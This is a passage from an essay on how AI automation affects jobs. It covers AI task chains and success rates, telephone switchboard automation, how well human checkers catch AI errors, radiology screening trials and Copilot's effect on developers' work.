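In the two-task job, a machine of quality 0.8 again does one task, so the job is 50% exposed. If customers want the best possible work, the worker spends all day on her remaining task and no labour is displaced. But if customers are content with the old standard of 0.25, she can reach it by spending only 31% of the day on that task, since 0.8 × 0.31 is about 0.25. An employer with the same amount of work then needs 69% less labour, so an exposure of 50% understates the loss. The focus mechanism protects jobs where customers will pay for better quality, so it probably protects more surgeons than writers of product descriptions.

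The number of tasks in a job matters too. Imas gives the example of a firm spending $10 million to automate one task. If the job has 19 other tasks that still need a person, the firm gets some extra output but keeps paying the wage, whereas automating the last remaining task saves the whole wage. Imas therefore worries more about America's roughly three million truck drivers than about management consultants, although consultants score higher on exposure. Long-haul drivers mostly just drive, and other people often handle the loading and logistics.

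A reader of that article was less optimistic about the consultants, arguing that firms may wait until outside developers have automated 19 of the 20 tasks, then pay to automate the last one. Consultants would become steadily more valuable until that last task was automated, when their value would suddenly fall. The two columns of the pay table show the same pattern. Rising pay in a partly automated job is good news for now, but weak evidence that the job is safe.

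Employers can also change which tasks belong to a job. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, gives the example of a radiologist who reads images and advises physicians, while another specialist monitors the technical quality of the AI. Once AI reads the images, a hospital could combine the advice and the monitoring in one job or keep them separate. Gans finds that a firm may protect its most expert job by adding other tasks to it and eliminate the less expert job that used to include the automated task. Researchers who tracked only the more expert job would then find no displacement.

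Recorded pay and hours may not show how automation has changed a job. Gans (2026) argues in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* that workers sometimes spend unpaid time on tasks they enjoy, so two jobs with identical payroll records can differ in the actual hours worked and in the tasks done.

### AI chains

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, tasks depend on one another because they share a worker's time. Tasks can also depend on one another because each uses the previous one's output. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) covers this second case and uses the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it.

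Each of these steps can be manual, augmented or automated. In a manual step, a person does the work without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person checks the output. In an automated step, AI does the work and the output goes to another AI step unchecked. If the data scientist asks an AI for a report and the AI finds and analyses the data itself, the first two steps are automated and the report is augmented. Together they form an AI chain, a series of consecutive steps in which a person checks only the final output.

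The person instructs the AI, checks the result, and tries again if anything has gone wrong. If each step succeeds independently, the average amount of human time is:

time for a chain = time to instruct and check one attempt ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where each q is the AI's success rate on one step. Adding a step to a chain lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds, but it doesn't add another check.

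Suppose a job has five steps that each take 10 minutes by hand, so the whole job takes 50 minutes. Instructing the AI and checking its output also takes 10 minutes, whether the AI does one step or all five. If the AI's success rate is 95% per step, giving it a single step takes 10 ÷ 0.95 = 10.5 minutes on average, slightly longer than doing that step by hand, so no step is worth giving to the AI on its own. Giving it all five steps as a chain takes 10 ÷ 0.95⁵ = 12.9 minutes on average and saves about three-quarters of the labour. An exposure index that scored each step separately would give this job a zero.

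The saving shrinks quickly as the success rate falls, and the best arrangement changes:

| Success rate per step | Minutes for one chain of five | Best arrangement | Minutes for the best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 12.9 | One chain of five | 12.9 |
| 80% | 30.5 | One chain of five | 30.5 |
| 75% | 42.1 | A chain of three and a chain of two | 41.5 |
| 70% | 59.5 | A chain of three, two steps by hand | 49.2 |
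| 65% | 86.2 | Everything by hand | 50 |

If the firm must choose between one long chain and no AI, it switches to the chain at a success rate of about 72.5% per step. At that rate, all five steps succeed one time in five, so the worker needs five attempts on average, and five 10-minute attempts take as long as doing the work by hand. If the firm can also use shorter chains, the first becomes worthwhile at 69.3%, and the single long chain is best from 75.5%. Either way, a rise of a few percentage points in the success rate changes the job from five manual steps to only instructing and checking.

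At these thresholds, the content of the job and the effect of further improvement change suddenly, but the amount of labour doesn't. At 72.5%, for instance, the chain and the manual method both take 50 minutes. By contrast, when an employer stops checking a single task, the remaining labour disappears all at once. Below 72.5%, a better tool saves no labour if the firm's only alternative to the manual method is the long chain, while just above it, one more percentage point saves more than three minutes. A firm could therefore get years of disappointing results from AI and then large savings from an ordinary upgrade.

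### Where the steps are and who does the checking

AI can only chain steps that are next to each other, so it can save very different amounts of time in two jobs with the same exposure. Demirer and colleagues compare jobs in which each step takes 5 minutes by hand and 1 minute per attempt with AI. The AI always succeeds at half the steps but succeeds only one time in ten at the others, which are therefore faster to do by hand. With ten steps, a job that alternates easy and hard steps takes 30 minutes, because a person has to check each easy step separately. If all the easy steps come first, one check covers them and the job takes 26 minutes. The difference grows with the number of steps.

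Firms also care about the wages of the people who do the checking. In the February version of their paper, Demirer and colleagues consider a job with one short, highly skilled step that is hard for AI and one long, less skilled step that is easy for it. They measure AI quality as the chance of success on a step of standard difficulty. As quality rises from 0.25 to 0.77, the cost of labour falls from 18 to about 12.5 because AI helps with the easy step, while the expert continues to do the hard one. At 0.77, the firm puts both steps into one chain and gives it to a single less skilled worker, which eliminates the expert's job. By a quality of 0.9, the cost has fallen to 4.2.

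In that example, the less skilled worker can judge the final output even though she couldn't do the expert work it depends on. That is plausible for a bridge design that someone can test in a simulation, but much less plausible for a tax scheme whose flaws won't show until an auditor examines it. If the checker needs the expert's skills, the firm has to keep paying an expert's wage, though for fewer hours.

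Another of their examples shows how a very unreliable tool could lead to more hours of work. An expert takes 5 hours to complete a step, at a wage of 5 an hour. With AI, a worker paid 1 an hour can do the step instead, but each attempt takes an hour and only one in eight succeeds. The step now takes 8 hours on average, but it costs 8 instead of 25. Errors have increased human labour by 60%, yet the expert has lost the work. Saying that errors keep "people" employed obscures this difference between the two workers.

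### Failures that repeat and failures that nobody notices

The formula for a chain assumes that steps fail independently, that earlier failures don't affect a new attempt's chance of success, and that the person always notices a failure. None of these assumptions is likely to be exactly true.

Independence covers two separate things, and they affect the result in opposite directions. If failures cluster in hard cases, so that the AI gets all five steps right in some cases and wrong in others, a chain succeeds more often than the formula suggests. But if a case that has failed once will always fail, trying again is a waste of time. The worker then does better to give up after one attempt and do the job by hand. With a success rate of 80% per step, the job takes:

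| How failures occur | Average minutes |
|---|---|
| Steps fail independently, and every attempt is a fresh chance | 30.5 |
| Steps fail independently, but a failed case always fails | 43.6 |
| All steps succeed in 80% of cases and always fail in the rest | 20 |

All three cases take less than the 50 minutes that manual work takes, but the time saved ranges from 13% to 60% even though the success rate per step is the same. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that real work is a mixture of these cases.

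Missed failures weaken the theory more. Suppose the person catches four failures in five, and failures are otherwise independent. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, 5.5% of the work she accepts contains an error. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, 29% does. In the 80% case, the chain also looks faster, taking 21.6 minutes instead of 30.5, because she doesn't redo the bad work she misses. An employer who measured only minutes per report would therefore reward careless checking.

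Longer chains may also take longer to check, since a person who sees only the finished report has to work out where its numbers came from. If each extra step adds 5 minutes to the check, an attempt at all five steps takes 30 minutes. The chain then saves time over manual work only if the success rate for each step is above about 90%, instead of 72.5%.

Software that tests the output between steps would have the opposite effect. Kremer describes Rembrandt's workshop, where assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was good enough. If software could reject a bad step as soon as the AI finished it, the AI could repeat that step without using human time. Errors would no longer multiply, so the chain would take about 10 minutes of human work even if each step succeeded 70% of the time. Steps that a computer can test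 are therefore much easier to chain than one would expect from their success rates alone.

### Evidence that neighbouring tasks matter

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions of their model. For the February version, they took about 18,000 tasks in 872 US occupations from the Department of Labor's list. They combined these with Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings and Anthropic's data on which tasks people use Claude for. The list doesn't record the order in which people do the tasks, so they had the AI model GPT-5-mini put each occupation's tasks into a sensible sequence.

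They predicted that tasks done with AI would come in runs. The average run was 1.45 tasks long, well above the average when they shuffled the tasks at random a thousand times. That is still very short, and many runs must have consisted of a single task.

They also predicted that AI use would be lower where the exposed tasks were scattered. To measure this, they counted each run of neighbouring exposed tasks as one block and every other task as its own block, then divided the number of blocks by the number of tasks. An occupation with five tasks, of which two neighbouring ones are exposed, scores 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Among occupations with equal exposure, when the score was 0.1 higher, the share of tasks executed by AI was 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points lower. This held only when exposed tasks included those that AI could do with the help of additional software, a definition that covered 44% of tasks.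 They found no clear relationship with a stricter definition that covered 14%.

Their last prediction was that people would be more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the tasks next to it. To test this, they compared similar tasks in different occupations. A task was 12 percentage points more likely to be executed by AI if AI also executed the task on one side of it. The gap was only 4 or 5 points when they compared tasks within the same narrow category of work, and in that comparison tasks two places away made no difference.

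An AI model chose the order of the tasks, which could have skewed the results, but two checks address much of this concern. Demirer and colleagues tried ten other prompts and got similar results. In the October revision, they added business processes whose order came from people who work with them, and found the same patterns.

A harder problem is that neighbouring tasks tend to resemble each other. Someone may use Claude to write both a report and its summary, and still read both carefully. The data show which tasks people used Claude for, but not whether they passed one task's output straight to the next without checking it, which is what defines a chain. The data also include some automated tasks followed by manual ones, which the model rules out, though Demirer and colleagues attribute this to differences in how Anthropic defines automation. The results are good evidence that AI use depends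 on neighbouring tasks, but only weak evidence that needing fewer checks is the reason. Demirer and colleagues don't claim that the relationships are causal.

### Telephone operators

The history of the American telephone shows how long dependence between tasks can delay automation, and what happens to workers when the delay ends. Operators originally connected every call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a machine that could connect calls instead. AT&T, which dominated the industry, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978.

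In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2023) used AT&T's archives to find out why this took almost ninety years. Poor reliability explains some of the first thirty years. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service, and machines didn't match operators' speed and error rates until about 1917.

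Connecting calls was tied to almost everything else AT&T did. Operators also timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing, helped callers who didn't know the number, and dealt with faults and emergencies. A machine that only connected calls left all of this undone. To automate, AT&T had to replace telephones, rewire exchanges, print new directories and teach the public to dial. Callers in large cities were used to asking for an exchange by name, which they couldn't dial until someone thought of putting letters next to the digits. Regulators had to approve any change in prices. Feigenbaum and Gross call this kind of work an "integral task", one tied to many of a firm's other activities.

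Some small independent companies adopted Strowger's machine long before AT&T did, especially in rural areas where it was hard to staff a switchboard around the clock. This suggests that the obstacle was partly the system AT&T had built around its operators, not just the task itself. A new company that designs its work around AI may likewise find it easier to adopt than an established company that buys the same tool.

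AT&T finally turned to automation because manual switching became slower and more expensive as cities grew. A network with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections. In 1917, AT&T began to recommend machines for its largest cities, where its engineers expected them to reduce the need for operators by 70% to 80%. Machines served 32% of the company's network by 1930 and 60% by 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross say the transition took decades mainly because machines saved little in small exchanges, though the Depression and the Second World War also delayed it.

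Nationally, this change was slow. The telephone industry employed about 140,000 operators in 1920 and nearly 190,000 in 1930, because the number of calls grew faster than the machines could take them over. But each city changed abruptly, when the company switched the lines over after two or three years of installing equipment, handing out telephones and hiring temporary operators. The sudden reorganisation that the chain model predicts for a single firm can look gradual in national figures, because places reach the threshold in different years.

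Feigenbaum and Gross found that after a city switched, the number of operators fell sharply, while the number of electrical engineers, mechanics, managers and service inspectors grew. Few of the operators, most of them young women, were likely to get those jobs. Their companion study, *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), followed individual operators through the census. Ten years after their city switched, these operators were more likely than comparable women elsewhere to have stopped working or to be in a lower-paid occupation. Young women who reached working age after the switch were about as likely to have jobs as before, because growth in secretarial, restaurant and other work made up for the lost operator jobs. The thirty years before 1919 gave AT&T time to prepare, but did little for the women who were working as operators when their city switched.

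## Whether people catch the machine's errors

After a city's telephones switched to dialling, AT&T kept some operators for calls that the machines couldn't handle. Employers who use AI often plan a similar arrangement, in which a tool does the routine work and a person catches its mistakes and handles the rest. The calculations so far have mostly assumed that this person finds every mistake. If people miss many of them, the employer pays for a checker without getting reliable work.

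### What automation leaves for people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the human operator. The operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and both tasks become harder as the system works better.

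Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly, while someone out of practice overshoots and has to adjust again. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for that. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills that their operators had learned by running the process manually and that later generations wouldn't have.

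Watching the machine is difficult too. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where very little happened. An alarm helps, but someone has to notice when it is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is odd to ask the operator to judge whether those decisions are right.

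Some of this applies less well to AI in offices. Someone who reviews contracts has something to read in every case, so the half-hour limit may not apply. Loss of skill seems a more general risk, though the evidence from AI is thin. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their hospitals introduced AI assistance, the doctors found a potentially precancerous growth in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI, down from 28.4%. But the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of the doctors' performance didn't fall significantly. The evidence from aviation is better established. Pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual skills but get worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, and these skills are closer to the ones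 a checker uses.

### Adding a detection rate

The detection rate, d, is the share of a tool's failures that the checker catches. If the tool's success rate is q, the share of finished work that is still wrong is:

errors left = (1 − q) × (1 − d)

A tool that is right 97% of the time, with a checker who catches 60% of its failures, still lets through errors in 1.2% of cases. If the detection rate falls as the tool improves, customers may see little benefit. Here is an example with made-up detection rates:

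| Tool's success rate | Failures the checker catches | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1.0% |
| 97% | 60% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 10% | 0.9% |

The tool in the last row fails a tenth as often as the one in the first, but almost as many errors get through.

Detection could well fall, because people in Lijo's model sensibly check less as errors become rarer. Using the earlier figure of five minutes to find an error, catching 60% of errors takes 4.6 minutes per draft, 90% takes 11.5 minutes and 99% takes 23. People's attention can also drift unintentionally, and a checker who rarely sees errors gets little practice at recognising them.

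Checkers can also spoil good work by "correcting" it. If they spoil a share f of the tool's correct output, checking improves accuracy only when (1 − q) × d is greater than q × f. With the 97% tool and a detection rate of 60%, checking lowers accuracy if the checker spoils more than about 1.9% of the correct output. With a 99% tool, the limit is 0.6%. In work that involves judgement, a competent person could easily exceed that limit.

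### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, the best-known experiment on attention and AI quality, the management researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 applications for a software job that needed strong mathematics. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested mathematical ability, so he knew which applicants were good enough to interview.

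He randomly gave the recruiters no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was always right. The instructions stated roughly how accurate the AI was, and recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They practised on the first 12 applications. These are his estimates for the other 32, leaving out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check:

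| AI's accuracy on its own | How often recruiters followed it | Seconds per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 | 72.3% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 | 75.4% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 | 74.4% |
| 100% | 85% | 19 | 84.8% |

This experiment is weak evidence that better AI leads to worse decisions, though people often cite it as proof. The one-point difference in accuracy between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be chance. On a second measure, which also took the recruiters' confidence into account, the group with the worse AI did better, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the better AI spent over a third less time on each application.

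The behavioural scientist Jason Collins doubts that repeating the experiment would produce the same difference in accuracy. In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), he notes that the instructions also differed in their wording (one AI was described as having performed "very well" and the other "well"), so it isn't clear what the recruiters were reacting to.

Collins points out that human checking can also lower accuracy, which is a bigger problem. The 85% AI would have scored 85% on its own, but the recruiters who used it scored 74%. They must have overturned at least an eighth of its correct recommendations, and more if they corrected any of its mistakes. Recruiters with the perfect AI were told it was more than 99% accurate, but still overruled it 15% of the time. Collins concludes that employers should take people out of such simple prediction tasks. That is reasonable for this task, but real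 recruiters look for more than mathematical ability and may have information about the job that the AI lacks.

The same pattern appears in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that Margondai and colleagues discuss. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. Most of the experiments used older, simpler systems and their results varied widely, so the averages may not hold for current AI. If the pattern holds, human checkers will add the least value where AI has improved the most.

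### Professionals and planted mistakes

In more recent experiments, researchers plant mistakes in AI output and count how many the reviewers catch. In one, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI drafts of replies to patients' messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors did not deal adequately with the errors.

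Experts who reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos did somewhat better. In *EduPanel* (2026), they caught 44% of the planted errors, including 29% of those that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If the system were right 97% of the time, they would object to about eleven of every hundred ratings, and only about one of those objections would be justified. Reviewers whose objections were nearly always wrong would probably learn to object less.

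Training people to use AI doesn't seem to be enough to ensure they catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with doctors who had completed such training. According to the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx, each doctor diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions if they chose. Doctors given error-free suggestions scored 84.9%, while those given suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 23 points. Both groups had AI, so the trial measures the effect of bad advice, not whether doctors do better with AI than without it.

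AI-Rx attributes the result to the way the brain works, but the trial can't establish that. Lijo raises the same difficulty about an experiment with management consultants. On a task the AI handled badly, consultants who used it were faster than those who didn't and 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much, or sensibly decided that a task in an experiment wasn't worth much checking. The cause matters for jobs because an employer can raise the detection rate by paying for more time or rewarding accuracy if people check too little because it isn't worth the effort, but paying more won't help much if their attention fails even when they try.

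The experiments could understate or overstate how well people catch errors. The doctors may have taken less care than usual because a missed error harmed no real patient. But planted errors are also common, appearing in half the cases in the diagnosis trial, and people may find it harder to stay alert when errors are rare.

Human checking works in some settings. Doctors have long used speech recognition to write up their notes, and *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The errors were frequent, and a misheard word often makes a sentence look odd. Omissions are harder to find because nothing on the page looks wrong. This suggests that people are best at checking tools that fail often. Employers are likely to replace those tools with better ones, which complicates the argument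 that errors protect jobs.

### Exceptions that take longer than average

Besides checking the tool's work, people handle the exceptions, the cases the tool can't complete. The tool's success rate is a poor guide to how much labour this takes. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) examines the reviews that companies carry out before they buy or launch software, and shows that a fifth of the cases can easily contain two-fifths of the work.

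Take 1,000 cases that used to need 100 hours of human work, and a tool that completes 800 of them. The hours left for people depend on what the other 200 are like:

| Assumption | Hours of human work left |
|---|---|
| Exceptions take as long as the average case | 20 |
| Exceptions always took twice as long as average | 40 |
| They also take half as long again now that they come from a tool | 60 |
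| People also spend a minute on each of the other 800 cases | 73 |

A company could automate 80% of its cases and yet save only 27% of the labour. The exceptions left to people may take longer than they used to, because the person starts from scratch and has to work out what the tool has already done. Bainbridge's operators had the same trouble when they took over a process they hadn't been running.

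In a larger example, Canale starts with review work that needs 140 full-time staff. With the tool, about 23% of cases go to people as exceptions. The company then needs as few as 44 people or as many as 169, depending on how long the exceptions take and how much review, rework and upkeep the system needs. Canale chose these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast, but they show that the share of cases a tool completes isn't enough to determine whether the amount of human work rises or falls.

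Exceptions aren't always harder than other cases. A handwritten invoice may take no longer to enter than a printed one. Mertens and colleagues found that AI was only slightly less likely to succeed at tasks that took ten times as long, so its failures on ordinary text-based work may not be concentrated in the long tasks. An employer can check whether its exceptions take longer than other cases by looking up how long such cases took before it had the tool.

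People who handle the cases a machine can't finish are in a stronger position than people who check its output. An employer can skip the checks, but if no one finishes a case, the customer gets nothing.

### Radiology

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. Benjamin Todd said in a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that the number of radiologists had risen and that their average US pay was around $500,000 a year. These are a commentator's round figures rather than official statistics, but they fit with other signs of demand, such as the record 1,208 places that US training programmes offered in diagnostic radiology in 2025.

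Todd's explanation is that radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images. They also talk to patients and colleagues, deal with broken machines and decide whether a scan can be trusted. This explains why the job hasn't disappeared, but not why employment has grown. If AI took over all the image reading, each patient would need a third less of a radiologist's time. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, employment would then fall by 18%. For it to rise, either the demand for scans must have grown a lot or hospitals must still be using radiologists to read most of the images, and probably both are true.

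Experiments help explain why hospitals haven't used AI assistants to cut the number of radiologists they employ. Margondai and colleagues describe one in which radiologists read mammograms (X-rays of the breast) with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. The most experienced did best, but even they got most of these cases wrong. Accuracy meant putting each mammogram in the right category on a standard scale, so a wrong answer didn't necessarily mean a missed cancer.

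Radiologists also ignore AI when it is right. In a large experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, also covered in that review, AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its opinion as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either a person or the AI alone, rarely to a person with AI help.

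In European breast screening, AI can save labour without relying on one person to check the machine. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, so AI can replace one of them. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk, then two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest. Screening with AI took 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening. Extra detections can include cancers that would never have caused harm, but the AI group did not have more cancers come to light between screenings than the standard group.

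ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a Stockholm hospital, tested something closer to direct replacement. Two radiologists and an AI system each assessed the mammograms of about 55,000 women, and radiologists then discussed any that at least one of the three had flagged. The two radiologists found 250 cancers, the AI alone found 246, and one radiologist plus the AI found 261. On these numbers, the remaining radiologist added 15 cancers to the AI's total.

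These trials show a large saving on one kind of image reading. Even cutting the work of reading every kind of scan by 44% would save only about 15% of a radiologist's total time, if Todd's estimate is right. American hospitals would save less from this change because only one radiologist normally reads each mammogram there, so there is no second reader to replace.

### Oversight as a source of jobs

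Valery Yakubovich, Peter Cappelli and Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton business school argue in a *Wall Street Journal* essay, summarised by Knowledge at Wharton, that AI will most likely create jobs because people have to supervise it closely to get usable results. Yakubovich asks who decides which summary is right if an AI gives several different ones of the same material. He also expects companies to hire people to organise the information that AI needs, and to avoid replacing staff with a technology that still makes mistakes. He limits his claim to the near term and leaves open what will happen in forty or fifty years.

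The essay describes AI as good mainly at summarising text and responding to prompts, which badly understates what current agents can do. Its point about cautious employers is less dated. But it assumes that people can provide the oversight, which Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, disputes.

Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He concluded that people largely can't provide the oversight these policies require, as Margondai and colleagues report, and that the policies can make flawed systems look legitimate and create a false sense of security. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2025) quotes another of his explanations, that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review. He proposes requiring agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

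The experiments mostly support Green, though "largely can't" is too strong where errors are easy to see, as in dictated notes. He and the Wharton professors could both be right, because an employer may pay for oversight that catches very few errors.

### Whether an ineffective check still protects a job

An employer that pays for its own mistakes and knows what share of errors its checkers catch has less reason to keep them if that share is low. In the earlier example of a 15-minute check and an error that costs 600 minutes of pay, checking stopped saving money once the tool was right 97.2% of the time. If checkers catch only 60% of errors, checking stops saving money at 95.4%, so these checkers would lose their jobs while the tool was still less accurate. Margondai and colleagues suggest that employers put known errors into the work and count how many their checkers find. Until employers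 do this, they may keep paying for checks that catch few errors or drop checks that catch most of them.

A legal requirement for human review can protect a checker's job no matter how few errors the checker finds. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) observes that human review is becoming the default safeguard in American rules on government use of AI. The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If governments adopted Green's proposal, that protection would depend on results. Some agencies would have to give their reviewers more time and training, and others might have to drop the algorithm and return the decisions to people. But an agency could instead replace human review with a safeguard that worked better.

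An organisation may keep a person in a job because it wants someone to be liable for decisions. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they barely control. This may protect some jobs, but not many, since one person can sign off a lot of work. The risk of blame could also make the job unpleasant enough that good people avoid it.

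The custom of keeping a person involved may be the least dependable protection for jobs. Bainbridge expected people to remain in automated systems partly because the public wouldn't accept high-risk systems without them. Yet passengers in several American cities now ride in driverless taxis. They seem to have accepted them once the service was available and had a reasonable safety record, so public unease may protect a job only until a company shows it can manage without the worker.

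## Software work: how AI changes the share of time spent on coding

If errors in AI output keep people employed, some of the time AI saves on producing work should go into checking it. Software is a good place to look for this because programmers took up AI early and much of their work is recorded on computers. The evidence seems to conflict. In the largest study of an early tool, developers with free access shifted towards coding, but in later studies, developers spent less of their time writing code and more directing and checking AI.

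Some of these studies measure time shares, the fraction of working hours that someone spends on a kind of work. Others measure activity shares, the fraction of recorded actions that are of that kind. Suppose a developer answers ten short questions in an hour, then spends three hours writing a feature and uploads it once. Coding takes up 75% of her time but accounts for only one of her eleven recorded actions, or 9%.

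### Free Copilot for the maintainers of popular projects

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Much of that code is open source, so anyone may use and change it. The maintainers who run an open-source project write code, but they also deal with bug reports and decide which outsiders' changes to accept. In June 2022 GitHub launched Copilot, an AI tool that suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. GitHub charged $10 a month for it but gave it free to maintainers of the top projects in a secret internal ranking.

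Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, used the cut-off in that ranking as a natural experiment, a method called regression discontinuity. Maintainers who just made the cut should be much like those who just missed it, so a difference between them at the threshold probably comes from the free access. The full dataset covers 187,489 developers week by week from July 2022 to July 2024, but the main estimates use only the first year and about 5,500 developers within 100 places of the threshold.

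The researchers sorted what each developer did in public on GitHub into categories. Coding includes starting a project, copying someone else's, uploading changes (a "push") and asking a maintainer to accept a change (a "pull request"). Project management includes opening, labelling, assigning and closing "issues", which are bug reports and requests. It also includes reviewing other people's pull requests, so in this study checking code counts as management. Across all 50,032 maintainers in the first-year data, coding made up 44% of recorded actions and project management 37%. Near the threshold, the figures were:

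| Kind of action | Share without free access | Change with free access |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 43.4% | +5.4 points |
| Project management | 40.2% | −10.0 points |
| Comments | 10.4% | −1.4 points |
| Starring a project | 3.5% | +4.5 points |
| Reactions and removed stars | 3.0% | +2.4 points |

The paper's headline results, a 12.4% rise in coding and a 24.9% fall in project management, are relative changes. Coding went from 43.4% to 48.8% of actions, and project management from 40.2% to 30.2%. (The published figures don't add up exactly.)

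The row for stars shows why these shares of actions shouldn't be read as shares of working time. Starring a project bookmarks it with one click. Starring's share of the total rose almost as much as coding's, but that doesn't mean Copilot led developers to spend a twelfth of their working time bookmarking projects. Pushes make up about 90% of the coding actions, and a single push can contain one corrected typo or a week's work.

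### How large the shift was

The reported effects are too large to come from the developers' own use of Copilot. Free access raised the share of developers who used it during the year only from about 10% to 16%, partly because GitHub didn't tell people that they qualified. The ten-point fall in project management is an average over everyone with free access, including the 84% who didn't use Copilot. To produce that average alone, the users would have had to cut project management by an average of 62 points each, but they only had about 40 points to cut. Maintainers of the same project often qualified together, so teammates' use may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

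Hoffmann and colleagues also compared how developers' work changed between the year before Copilot's general release and the year after. Here, free access raised coding's share of their work by only 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points and lowered project management's share by 0.6 to 1.1 points. Much of the gap at the threshold may therefore have existed before anyone had free access, although the researchers found no jump there in followers, experience or other traits they could check. The main estimates also shrink by about half when they include only developers within 35 to 38 places of the threshold.

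All the methods show an effect in the same direction. The safest conclusion is that early Copilot moved maintainers' recorded activity towards coding, but probably by much less than the headline figures. The effect peaked in the third quarter after launch, at about 10% for coding and 27% for project management in relative terms, and later settled at around 2.5% and 8%.

### Working alone on new projects

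Most of the increase in coding came from pushes. Developers with free access created slightly more projects, but they copied fewer existing ones and submitted fewer pull requests, the usual steps for contributing to someone else's work. They closed more issues but reviewed fewer pull requests. Their projects had on average about 17 fewer collaborators than those of developers without free access, which had 22. They tried more projects that were new to them and used about 19% more programming languages.

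Hoffmann and colleagues think that asking Copilot replaced asking other people, and that easier coding encouraged developers to experiment. Both explanations are plausible, but if developers moved to small projects of their own, they would have had less management to do anyway, because nobody else was sending them code. An autocomplete tool doesn't review pull requests, so the fall in reviewing isn't evidence that AI had taken over the checking.

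Developers whom the paper classes as having lower ability changed the most. It estimates ability from four measures: the age of the developer's GitHub account, followers, achievement badges, and the share of a project's changes that the developer made. Among developers with newer accounts, coding rose by 11.2 points and project management fell by 16.0. Among those with older accounts, coding rose by 2.5 points and project management fell by 6.7. All of these developers maintained popular software, so even the less able half were not beginners.

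Another study of Copilot's launch, *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI* (Ye, 2025), found a different split in open-source projects run by listed American companies. Senior developers became more productive at coding, while juniors moved towards more creative projects. Ye's explanation is that juniors want to impress employers, who are no longer impressed by routine code that an AI could have written.

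### When more coding takes less time

The theoretical model in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper can be used to show how activity shares and time shares come apart. A worker divides a fixed budget of effort, which we can treat as hours, between coding and project management. How she responds when coding gets quicker depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily she replaces one activity with the other. (It is not the same as demand elasticity, which describes customers.) If she values the two activities equally, and a coding action takes p times as long as a management action, then:

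coding actions ÷ management actions = p^(−σ)

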